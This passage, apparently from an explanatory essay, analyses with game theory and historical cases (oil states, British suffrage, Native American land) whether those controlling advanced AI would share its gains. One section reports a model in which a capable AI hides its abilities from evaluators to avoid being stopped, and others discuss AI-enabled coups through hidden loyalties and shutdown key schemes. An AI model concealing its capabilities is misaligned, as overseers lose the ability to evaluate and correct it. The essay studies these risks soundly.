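A group that could supply itself would lose nothing if other people stopped working for it, but it could still lose a lot if they sabotaged its data centres or went to war with it. It might share some of its wealth to avoid that.

### Why both sides usually prefer a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when war leaves both of them with less to divide. He starts from the idea that some peaceful division should always be better for both than fighting.

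Suppose a controlling group and a rival state disagree over resources worth 100. The rival has a 20% chance of winning a war and taking everything, and fighting would cost each side 5. On average, war would leave the rival with 20 − 5 = 15 and the group with 80 − 5 = 75. The rival therefore prefers any deal that gives it more than 15, and the group prefers any deal that costs it less than 25. Fearon calls the gap between these two figures the bargaining range:

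p − c < rival's share < p + C

Here p is the rival's chance of winning, and c and C are the losses that war would cause the rival and the group, as fractions of the total. The rival gets at least 15 even though it produces nothing the group wants. If the rival had no chance of winning, the group would still give up as much as 5 to avoid a war, but it might not have to, because the rival would lose 5 by starting one.

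Wars still happen, partly because states hide their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan knew more about both armies but couldn't prove its strength without giving away its plans. A country with a secret method of disabling data centres would have the same difficulty.

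Another reason is the advantage of striking first. Suppose the rival would win 30% of the time if it attacked first but only 10% if the group did. The rival will attack unless it gets at least 25, and the group will attack unless it can keep at least 85, so no division satisfies both. If the advantage were smaller, with the rival winning 22% or 18% of the time, both sides would accept any division that gave the rival between 17 and 23. Fearon doubts that this problem has caused wars by itself, because even the leaders of 1914, who thought attackers had a large advantage, had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. But a cyberattack that shut down a rival's AI within minutes could give the attacker a larger advantage than any weapon those leaders had.

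### A rival that is about to become weaker

Now suppose the rival expects its chance of winning to fall from 20% to 5% as the group's AI improves. After that, the group would give it at most 10 and possibly nothing, whereas war today is worth 15 to the rival. The group might promise to keep giving the rival 20, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. A side that is gaining power can't credibly promise to stick to today's terms, which is known as a commitment problem.

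The group could try paying more now to make up for lower payments later. Suppose this year's output is 10% of the total value of present and future output. If the group hands over all of this year's output and 10% of everything after that, the rival gets 10% + 9% = 19% of the total, which is better for it than fighting. But if AI makes the economy grow so fast that this year's output is only 2% of the total, the same offer comes to 11.8%, and the rival fights. Rapid growth makes peace harder to secure here, even though it is usually a reason to expect generosity, because what the group can hand over today is tiny compared with what it can later refuse to pay.

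The declining side in this example fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism is behind preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Advanced chips are a modern example of something that affects future bargaining power. A group that keeps the peace by giving its rival food or medicine is no weaker the next year, but if it gives chips, the rival may be able to demand more.

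### Stopping the AI while people still can

Mohseni applies the commitment problem to people and AI. In his model, people can stop the development of more capable, independent AI after a first period, and both sides then keep what they have. If people let it continue, they have to accept whatever the stronger AI later agrees to.

Suppose people and an AI now produce 100 together, of which people get 20. A more capable AI would produce 1,000. It could give people 50 and keep 950, which would be better for both than halting development now. But if people expect the more capable AI to give them only 10, they will halt development, and people will miss a possible gain of 30 and the AI one of 870. Mohseni shows that a binding promise would prevent this loss, as would an AI that cared enough about people. The same applies to a company that its government can still shut down, so the company has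 a selfish reason to look for promises it can't break.

People also have to know when to stop. Mohseni finds that a highly capable AI has a reason to seem less capable if people would stop it on learning the truth. It gains from hiding if:

cost of hiding < (1 − η) × V

η is the chance that evaluators notice and V is what the AI gains if development continues. If V is 100 and evaluators catch 30% of attempts, hiding pays as long as it costs less than 70. Even an AI that cares about people might hide its abilities, if it values continuing, so hiding them would not prove bad intentions. Mohseni therefore advises against deciding whether to stop on the basis of capability alone. Companies and states that fear sabotage have a similar reason to hide how good their AI is.

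### How a stake in the winner could make a race safer

Sharing could also reduce the danger of an accident. Bostrom and colleagues warn that developers racing to build superintelligence may spend less on safety research, refuse to wait for tests and avoid methods of control that use a lot of computing power.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model such a race. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. Losing is therefore as bad as a disaster when e is 1, while a team doesn't mind who wins safely when e is 0.

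If two teams know each other's capability, the leader can afford this much safety:

safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team would overtake it by choosing a little under 0.3, because a 30% chance of winning safely is better than certain defeat. To make overtaking pointless, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.4.

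A promise to share the prize lowers enmity. If the winner pays the loser part of what it gains, enmity becomes 1 minus the loser's part divided by the winner's. With the same lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Winner keeps | Loser gets | Chance of disaster | Leader's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 80% | 20 |
| 80 | 20 | 73% | 21 |
| 70 | 30 | 65% | 24.5 |
| 60 | 40 | 40% | 36 |
| 55 | 45 | 0% | 55 |

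The leader does best by promising away almost half of the prize, because the prize will then probably survive, and that is worth more to the leader than trying to keep all of it and probably losing it. Small promises achieve little in a close race. A leader that was ahead by 0.5 could make its AI completely safe by promising away a third of the prize.

The table assumes that twice as much money is twice as good. A country that mainly wanted its people to live well might value a tenth of a vastly larger economy almost as much as nine-tenths, and then a small share would be enough to stop it racing. But a country that feared domination by the winner would keep racing however much money the winner offered.

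Armstrong and his co-authors also find that extra teams can make a race more dangerous, and that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. Inspections meant to build trust could therefore lead teams to take more risks if they revealed that a race was close, unless inspectors could also check that the teams were taking precautions.

The model leaves out the possibility that the teams agree to slow down. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

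### Deterrence between AI powers

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that states can already deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. A state that saw a rival close to building superintelligence would regard the project as a threat to its survival and could sabotage it. It might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on the rival's training runs, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centres. If every state expects this, none can gain by rushing ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

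A state's ability to sabotage could also earn it a share. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the leading state's project succeeded. Sabotage has a 60% chance of stopping the project, and the rival would lose 20 from retaliation. Sabotage would therefore save the rival 60 on average, for a net gain of 40. To persuade the rival not to sabotage the project, the leader would have to make it at least 40 better off.

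Nuclear deterrence has worked partly because a missile launch is hard to miss and no country can reliably destroy all of another's weapons. AI differs on both points. Nobody knows exactly how close to superintelligence a project can get before it becomes dangerous, so a rival might attack a harmless project or wait too long. A leader could also spread its computing over many hidden sites or use its AI to defend them. If the rival expected sabotage to stop working next year, it would have the same reason to act now as the declining state in Fearon's model.

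Deterrence protects only those who can carry out a threat. The United States and China might each be able to disrupt the other's AI, but Kenya probably couldn't disrupt either. Two powers that deterred each other could keep the gains between them and still have no reason to share with anyone else.

### Selling shares to the world

A state that owned part of the leading AI company would lose money by sabotaging it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes that private companies develop the most advanced AI under rules set by their host government, and that people and states everywhere be allowed to buy shares in them. He compares this with a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project and with international projects modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, or Intelsat, through which many countries jointly owned communications satellites.

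The proposal's main advantage is that it uses existing companies, stock markets and property law. Rival governments would not have to agree on how to run a joint laboratory, and a country that had fallen behind could buy a stake in the leader instead of racing it.

However, people can buy shares only in proportion to the money they have. The proposal would spread ownership more widely than a national monopoly would, but a poor country would own very little unless somebody gave it shares.

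Buyers also have to pay for the gains they expect. A share with a 10% chance of being worth $1,000, and otherwise worthless, should sell for about $100. On average, then, buyers gain nothing, and whoever owned the company before the sale keeps the benefit. Buying could still make sense as insurance, because the share pays out in the future where AI has made the buyer's work worthless. A fund for a country with many taxi drivers and call-centre workers might want such insurance more than a rich investor does.

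Foreign shareholders would also depend on the host government, which could tax the company heavily or freeze their shares. Governments that consider AI vital to their security might not let rivals invest at all. The plan would be easiest to carry out among allies, who are already the least likely to attack one another.

### Sharing income and sharing access

Trade and investment may not be enough for poor countries, since full automation would end the growth that let many of them catch up. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways of helping them. Richer countries or companies could share the resources for building AI (such as computing power and data), give people access to finished AI systems, or pass on part of the income from AI.

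These have very different effects on security:

| What a country receives | Can the provider withdraw it? | What the country could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Only future payments | Buy whatever sellers will supply |
| Use of a model that runs on the provider's computers | Yes, at any time | Raise output, within limits the provider sets |
| Advanced chips | Not easily once delivered | Run its own AI, including for military use |
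| A model's weights | No | Copy the model and remove its safeguards |

Money is the least dangerous thing to share, but it leaves the recipient dependent on the next payment. Chips and weights protect a country better because it can keep using them after the provider turns hostile. The provider worries about sharing them for the same reason, since it can no longer control their use.

The worry about misuse grows with the number of people who have the technology. Bostrom and colleagues consider the possibility that superintelligence will lead to a cheap, easily built weapon that could destroy humanity. If each holder had a 0.1% chance of using it in a given year, the yearly risk would be about 1% with ten holders and 63% with a thousand. A country that received money, or cures and crops designed by AI, would not add to this risk the way a country with its own unrestricted superintelligence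 might.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial precedent. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return they can get help with peaceful nuclear technology. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which the United States and its allies would regulate their own AI, share its benefits with other countries and keep dangerous systems from spreading. But India, which never signed the treaty, used a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974. General-purpose AI is even harder to restrict to peaceful work, since a model that can design drugs may also be able to design poisons.

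Restricting access to AI can also create security risks. Clément Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when OpenAI's models hacked his company in the summer of 2026, the safeguards in closed American models stopped his staff from using them for defence. They used an open Chinese model instead. Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". A country can reasonably suspect that a rival's safety rules are also meant to keep it weak, and offering it money would not remove that suspicion.

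### What the United States and China discussed in autumn 2026

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold further talks on AI's "risks and benefits" and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Neither side explained what would count as an incident. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

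Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi again called for keeping AI under human control, according to *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language report from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

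The two governments' published descriptions of these agreements do not mention dividing the income from AI, between themselves or with anyone else. The word "benefits" could cover this, but their main economic dispute was about access. Roytburg reports that looser American controls on chip exports were among Xi's top requests in September. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found the dispute still unresolved in November.

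The leaders of the 21 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation economies, also meeting in Shenzhen, came closer to addressing distribution when they adopted a statement on using new technology for jobs and prosperity. Xinhua announced it in *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026).

China has done more than the United States to present itself as willing to share. In July, it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 28 other countries, none of them a major Western democracy. The founding agreement says AI should benefit all humanity, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Roytburg describes the organization's appeal to developing countries as a promise to share AI itself, so that a few American companies don't dominate it. Open Chinese models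 already give other countries AI they can use without permission, but they don't entitle anyone to a share of Chinese AI companies' earnings.

An incident channel could still help indirectly. If it stopped the two governments from mistaking an accident for an attack, they would have more time to negotiate about everything else, including money.

### Whether rulers will still need soldiers and police

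Most people don't command an army or own part of a chip company. Their main protection against their own government has been that it needs other people to enforce its orders. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power. Their coup collapsed after special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, an order that obedient robots would have carried out.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a very small group seize power even in an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AIs loyal to them personally. Someone could also build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that the army then adopted, or reserve the most capable AI for a few people. The paper recommends that AIs refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and that no single person control the AIs an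 army relies on.

The rule that Bessent described, under which humans take part in military decisions, would not be enough to protect the public. If 10,000 armed drones each had a human operator, a ruler would need the consent of thousands of people to fire on a crowd, but the rule would also be met if one loyal officer approved orders for all 10,000. Requiring consent protects the public only if many people have to give it and some of them might refuse. The rule also covers only armies, while rulers usually turn first to the police to deal with protesters.

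Trammell and Patel think democracy could still survive, because power can come from being "sufficient for destruction" as well as from being necessary for production. AI may let many more people cause serious damage, for example by making biological weapons. They imagine a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. Such blackmail is illegal, but they note that laws are a political choice. They don't recommend blackmail, and they hope for a system in which ordinary people have enough power to demand a say but not enough to destroy the world. They compare this to exercise, which people had to start doing at the gym once their work no longer kept them fit.

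They show that people who are economically useless can still have power, but the power to destroy is a poor substitute for a strike. Unlike a strike, a virus can't be called off once it is released. It would also kill the blackmailer's own neighbours, so a ruler might not believe the threat. And the threat would frighten an AI, which couldn't catch the virus, much less than it would frighten human rulers.

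The more groups that could do damage, the stronger the ruler's reason to disarm them before they act. Suppose an economy produces 100 and one group could destroy 1. The ruler would rather pay that group a little less than 1 than suffer the damage. But if 200 separate groups could each destroy 1, buying them all off could cost more than the economy produces, and the ruler would do better to spend the money on surveillance and disarm them.

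Mohseni expects the damage people can do to shrink as a share of a growing economy. This is probably true of blocking roads or cutting power lines. It might not be true of malicious software that spreads by itself, which could disable half of a large network as easily as half of a small one. But a superintelligence would be good at finding and repairing weaknesses in its own network, and if it did this faster than people could find new ones, the threat would disappear.

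A safer kind of leverage would be the ability to interrupt the AI without destroying anything. Suppose five independent bodies, such as a court, a parliament and three regional governments, each held a key to the country's largest data centres, and any three together could shut them down. They could stop a ruler from using the AI against the public, then turn the AI back on after an agreement. No single extremist could use this power, and the ruler couldn't remove it by bribing one official. This would work only if the machines guarding the data centres let the key holders in even when the ruler ordered them not to.

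## How rulers have treated people they did not need

No ruler has been able to do without people entirely. But some have lived on oil money instead of taxes, and others have wanted a people's land and had no use for their work. Their behavior is the closest thing to evidence about how a self-sufficient group would treat everyone else.

### Whether oil money keeps dictators in power

Drago and Laine's comparison of AI with oil rests on decades of research into rentier states. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, the political scientist Ross (2001) tested that question with data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. After allowing for differences in income, religion and past government, he found that states with oil exports one standard deviation higher scored about half a point lower on a 0 to 10 democracy scale five years later. For a state as dependent on oil as Angola or Kuwait, the difference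 was about 1.5 points.

The effect was strongest in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year, Ross's model predicts a loss of 0.93 points if income per person was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Exports of food and other farm products did not have this effect. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them rather than to the government.

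Ross mostly compared countries with one another, and Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. He mentions in a footnote that the effect stopped being statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, mainly used this kind of comparison, with records going back as far as 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight seemed to become less democratic as their reliance grew. Nineteen became more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

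Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and came to a different conclusion. They point out that an oil state can become more democratic and still fall behind similar countries without oil. If its democracy score rises from 30 to 40 while theirs rise from 30 to 60, oil may have held it back, but its own scores would not show this.

They also argue that we can learn little about rulers with oil money from most of those two centuries. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. By one estimate, governments' share rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democracies more than twice as often as countries with oil, and five times as often as the larger producers.

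This reading is more convincing because it explains both sides' findings, but the effect is modest. Andersen and Ross estimate that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 to 4.7 points out of 100 over five years, depending on when they assume the change began. Oil accounts for only about 3% of the variation in scores within oil-producing countries after 1984.

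Rulers also seem to share more power when their revenue falls. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) covers 36 countries whose production had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores were about 9 points out of 100 higher than the trend among oil producers would predict. In the countries with financial records, government revenue had dropped by about 10% of national output after ten years. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. A government funded by AI might never go through this, because its income would not run out.

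In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner doubt that oil harms democracy as a general rule. They find the harm almost entirely in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, while oil producers in Latin America became democratic. They also think the smallest Gulf monarchies distort the statistics, since similar places without oil may not have survived as separate states to be counted.

Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, answers sceptics by citing a review that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a clear negative effect of oil on democracy overall. He adds that oil companies avoid badly governed countries, which should make the link between oil and dictatorship look weaker than it is. But he describes the evidence on democracies as mixed. Oil probably helps dictators stay in power, but whether it turns democracies into dictatorships is much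 less certain.

### What oil rulers did with the money

A dictator can still share his country's wealth. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 per person, and one man ruled each country for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

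Eibl and Hertog (2024) make this comparison in *From Rents to Welfare* and attribute the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. Oman's rulers faced an armed rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s, and built clinics and schools to win people over. Eibl and Hertog also test the explanation worldwide, comparing oil-rich and oil-poor states that faced such threats with similar states that did not. If they are right, Omanis got a share because they could have overthrown the government. A ruler whose robots could defeat any rebellion would not have that reason to share.

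Small concessions may not prevent violence. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds, in a theoretical model, that handing over a large share of oil money can prevent violence, while a small share can set it off. In the model, payments made directly to people work best.

The richest Gulf states do not fit the intelligence curse neatly. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, citizens make up only about a tenth of the population. Foreigners do most of the work, yet the citizens receive the secure government jobs, free health care and subsidies. The rulers need foreign workers as a group but can easily replace any one of them. They hardly need their citizens' labour but have other reasons to keep them content, including family and tribal ties and the risk of a revolt. Having so few citizens also makes it easier to be generous to each one. Spending $10 billion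 a year would provide over $33,000 each for 300,000 citizens, but only about $333 each for 30 million.

### Norway, Alaska and the institutions that came first

Norway had been an independent democracy since 1905 and had an honest civil service when companies found its main oil fields around 1970. The government taxes oil profits heavily and saves the money in a fund that invests abroad. Under its guideline, the government spends only about what it expects the fund to earn in an average year, currently 3% of the fund's value. By 2025 the fund held over $300,000 per Norwegian.

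Alaska's voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of oil royalties into a permanent fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Trammell and Ho note that Alaskans receive cash, whereas Norway's fund pays for public services. The Alaskan constitution protects the savings but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut that year's dividend by half, to about $1,000 per resident, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

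Equatorial Guinea's president had been a dictator for more than ten years when large-scale oil production began in the 1990s. The obvious explanation for the contrast with Norway is that oil strengthens whatever institutions a country already has.

Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, tested this in 12 countries. They compared each country with a combination of other countries that had previously followed the same path towards or away from democracy. The comparison covered the period after the country's oil discoveries had peaked, when they expected rulers to guard the remaining oil more jealously. India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, did no worse than their comparison groups. Almost all the others did worse, and the affected countries ended up about 8% less democratic than their comparison groups on average.

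The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* reports that, among 1,255 leaders in 158 countries, giant oil discoveries made leaders safer in office only where democracy was weak. *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, by Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, finds that natural resources raise a country's income if its institutions reward production, and lower it if they reward grabbing. *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, concludes that oil wealth has not fundamentally changed politics in Guyana, which began pumping oil in 2019.

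But good institutions do not guarantee that a country will stay democratic. Venezuela was a democracy for about four decades, and Smith and Waldner cite arguments that oil money helped keep it one. It has since become a dictatorship.

Norway is also a flawed model for AI because its government has never stopped needing its people. Oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue, and most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay taxes. Most countries that had strong institutions before they found oil also kept needing taxpayers, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed to their success. Full automation would remove the need for taxpayers, and similar success would then depend on the institutions alone.

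### Why elites gave people the vote

Norwegians could claim the oil money because they already had the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson, whose theory Garfinkel uses, argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that European elites shared power because they feared revolution and could not prevent it with promises.

Suppose a revolution is possible in only one year out of five, when workers are angry and organised. The elite hands over 10 in that year and nothing in the other four, so workers receive an average of 2 a year. If workers think a revolution would leave them with 5 a year, these occasional payments won't satisfy them. The right to vote will satisfy them if it brings them 6 every year, because they keep it even in years when they can't revolt.

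The paper's evidence is mostly historical. Britain, France, Germany and Sweden all extended the vote during or soon after serious unrest. Income inequality in England and Wales then fell, from a Gini coefficient of about 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901. This is suggestive, but unions, schools and industry were growing at the same time. *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) argues instead that many members of the British elite wanted a wider electorate because it would make politicians spend less on favours and more on things like clean water.

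In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) tested the role of fear in extending the vote. In 1830 and 1831, farm labourers across southern England burned barns and smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. These protests, known as the Swing riots, fell between two parliamentary elections. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. Constituencies with more riots nearby then elected more politicians who favoured reform, and in 1832 Parliament extended the vote.

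The study is strong evidence that nearby violence changed how people with power behaved. But the rioters gained little. The courts hanged 19 of them and sent around 500 to Australia. The 1832 reform gave the vote mainly to middle-class men with property, and most farm labourers could not vote until 1884. The rioters were people whom machines were replacing, and the elite responded to the threat by sharing power with a different group whose support it wanted more. A company or government that controlled superintelligence might likewise answer a revolt by the unemployed with a generous deal for chip makers and generals.

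### When settlers wanted land

In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Anderson and McChesney study how Europeans in North America dealt with Native Americans as the Europeans gradually became far stronger. Fur traders depended on Native Americans to trap animals and prepare the skins, and were few in number and far from help, so they usually traded. Settlers who came to farm wanted the land itself and had no need for its owners.

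Even so, colonists and later the United States government acquired much of the land by treaty as long as fighting was expensive. Anderson and McChesney stress that it mattered who paid for a war. Suppose a tribe would sell some land for 40, and taking it by force would cost 50. If the settlers have to do the fighting themselves, they will buy the land. If a national army fights for them and other taxpayers cover all but 5 of the cost, they will prefer war, although it costs the country more than buying would. The most the tribe could then get from a treaty would be 5.

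The United States built up a larger permanent army after its war with Mexico in the 1840s. By Anderson and McChesney's count, battles with Native Americans rose from dozens in a typical decade before 1850 to several hundred in the 1860s. In 1871 Congress stopped making treaties with tribes. The timing fits their explanation but does not prove it. The government may have enlarged the army because it expected more wars. Gold rushes and railways were also bringing settlers onto the Great Plains in the same years. Disease had killed far more Native Americans than battles did, and had weakened many tribes before the settlers arrived.

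Productivity and legal rights did not protect the Cherokee from expulsion. They had farms, a newspaper and a written constitution, and in 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory. The federal government forced them out in 1838 anyway, and about 4,000 of roughly 16,000 people are thought to have died.

The United States kept taking land from Native American tribes after they could no longer fight. An 1887 law divided much of their shared land into private plots and opened the rest to settlers. By 1934, when Congress ended the policy, tribal holdings had shrunk from about 138 million acres to 48 million, around 2% of the country, and much of what remained was land that few settlers had wanted. Tribes have since regained some land and won compensation for past seizures, although they were no stronger militarily. This is some evidence that a dominant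 power's attitudes can improve, but they improved after the tribes had lost most of their land.

### Support for people who do not work

Rich democracies today are the best counterexample to the claim that rulers neglect people they do not need. They spend about 8% of their output on public pensions, and they also support people whose disabilities prevent them from working. Trammell and Ho conclude that no law of nature prevents such transfers from continuing indefinitely. Whether the transfers would continue under full automation depends on why people support them now.

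In American presidential elections, about three-quarters of citizens over 65 vote, compared with about half of those under 25. Pensioners can therefore punish a government that cuts their income. People can have this protection without working, but only if those who control the AI obey election results.

A worker who expects to grow old has a selfish reason to support public pensions. If he pays in 8 a year for 40 years and then receives 16 a year for 20 years, he gets back what he paid. Someone who owned a thousand robots would not expect to need a public pension, so he would gain nothing from paying for other people's.

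Many workers would have to support their own parents if the state did not. Family ties do not depend on jobs, so they would still give a large ruling group a reason to look after many outsiders. They would protect far fewer outsiders if the group had only a few hundred members, and none if an AI were in charge.

Most people think it would be wrong to let the old and disabled starve. Trammell and Ho suggest that taxes can enforce such a norm much as their philanthropic equilibrium does, because rich people's taxes pay for the courts that punish any of them who cheat. Like that equilibrium, the arrangement could end if the rich agreed to stop paying, but it does not depend on what the recipients can produce.

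England supported its poor long before they could vote, which makes it a useful test of norms. From 1601, every parish had to tax local property to help people who were old, sick or out of work, and in the early nineteenth century this cost about 2% of national income. The motive was partly kindness, but farmers also wanted labourers to stay in the village through the winter for the harvest. In 1834, two years after a reform gave the vote to many middle-class taxpayers, Parliament made relief much harsher. Spending per person fell by about two-fifths within a decade.

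Norms of supporting people who cannot work can also collapse. Germany introduced one of the first national pension systems in 1889. Fifty years later, its Nazi government began murdering disabled people, whom its propaganda called a burden on taxpayers. It killed about 250,000 of them. Protests by relatives and clergy led Hitler to halt the gassing of patients in 1941, but doctors and nurses went on killing them with drugs and starvation. The regime killed people it considered useless even though they cost the state little and had families who cared about them.

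Today's transfers therefore seem unlikely to rest on norms alone. They are safest where several of these reasons apply. Full automation would end the support that comes from workers who expect to grow old, and votes would no longer protect transfers if a group ignored elections.

### How closely these cases resemble a self-sufficient AI power

| Case | What those in power still needed | What would be different with self-sufficient AI |
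|---|---|---|
| Oil states | Officials, soldiers, foreign workers and foreign buyers | Machines could replace them all, and the income would not run out |
| Britain in 1832 | Labourers, soldiers and the support of the middle class | Machines could do the work and put down riots |
| Settlers on Native American land | The land, but not its owners | The group could be far richer, and might want less of what others have |
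| Pensions in rich democracies | Workers' taxes and voters' consent | The taxpayers would be owners who never expect to need support |

The settlers are the closest match, because they could already do without the people whose land they took. Their case also had the worst outcome. But most settlers were poor farmers, and a little more land mattered a great deal to them. A group that already had more than it could use would have less reason to take what others owned, unless its goals were insatiable.

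The resemblance also depends on who controls the AI. An elected government that took charge of superintelligence would start much as Norway did when it found oil, with courts, voters and a history of paying pensions, though it would need its taxpayers much less. A company would start with shareholders and a legal duty to obey the state. A small group that seized power would be more like the ruling circle in Equatorial Guinea, except that it would not need to keep soldiers loyal.

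Historical cases are least useful for predicting how an AI acting on its own goals would treat people. Every ruler in these cases was human and had relatives among the ruled, or at least some sense of pity or shame, yet many treated people terribly. An AI might have been trained to care about people more reliably than any king did, or it might not care at all.

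## Whether a promised share can be made to last

A company or government can promise people a share of AI's future profits while it still depends on them. This creates a commitment problem, because most of the money would fall due after the company or government had stopped needing them. Whether the promise lasts depends on who can change it and whether the people expecting the money can stop them.

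### A pledge made before there are profits to share

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI companies commit themselves in advance to giving away part of any extreme profits, meaning profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The clause measures profits against world output and takes a larger fraction as they grow. With world output at $120 trillion, a schedule of this kind might look like this:

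| Part of a company's yearly profit | Fraction it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to $120 billion (0.1% of world output) | Nothing |
| From there to $1.2 trillion (1%) | 1% |
| From there to $12 trillion (10%) | 20% |
| Anything above that | 50% |

A company that made $2.4 trillion in profit would owe about $251 billion, or $30 for every person in the world. If it made $24 trillion, it would owe $8.2 trillion, or nearly $1,000 per person. No AI company is close to making this much yet. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate, its profit would be about $7 billion a year, which would have to grow about 16-fold before the company owed anything.

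A company has a reason to sign early a clause that promises a share of its earnings, because the promise is cheap while success is unlikely. If it has a 1% chance of earning $2.4 trillion, the clause costs it $2.5 billion on average, and in return it may win goodwill from employees, governments and the public. Once the company is certain to earn the money, the clause costs $251 billion, and the company then has the strongest incentive to escape it.

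Somebody would have to enforce the company's promise to share its gains. American courts often won't enforce a promise if the person who made it got nothing in return, although they are more lenient about pledges to charities. AI companies could solve this by making the promise to one another, so that each could sue the winner. But the losing companies would gain nothing from a payment to the world's poor, so the winner could offer two of them $10 billion each to release it from the agreement, and all three would be better off. A safer arrangement would give the right to sue to a foundation that would receive the money and could not legally settle for a token sum. Even then, the company might move its AI into a new firm that had never signed the agreement.

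### How OpenAI's profit cap disappeared

OpenAI made a promise much like this in 2019 and dropped it six years later. It had started as a charity. When it needed more money for compute, it set up a company that the charity controlled and investors could buy into. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later ones. Any returns above the limits would go to the charity.

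OpenAI weakened the promise before dropping it. The Economist reported in 2023 that it had changed the terms so that the limit would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times would become about 620 times after ten years and 3,800 times after twenty.

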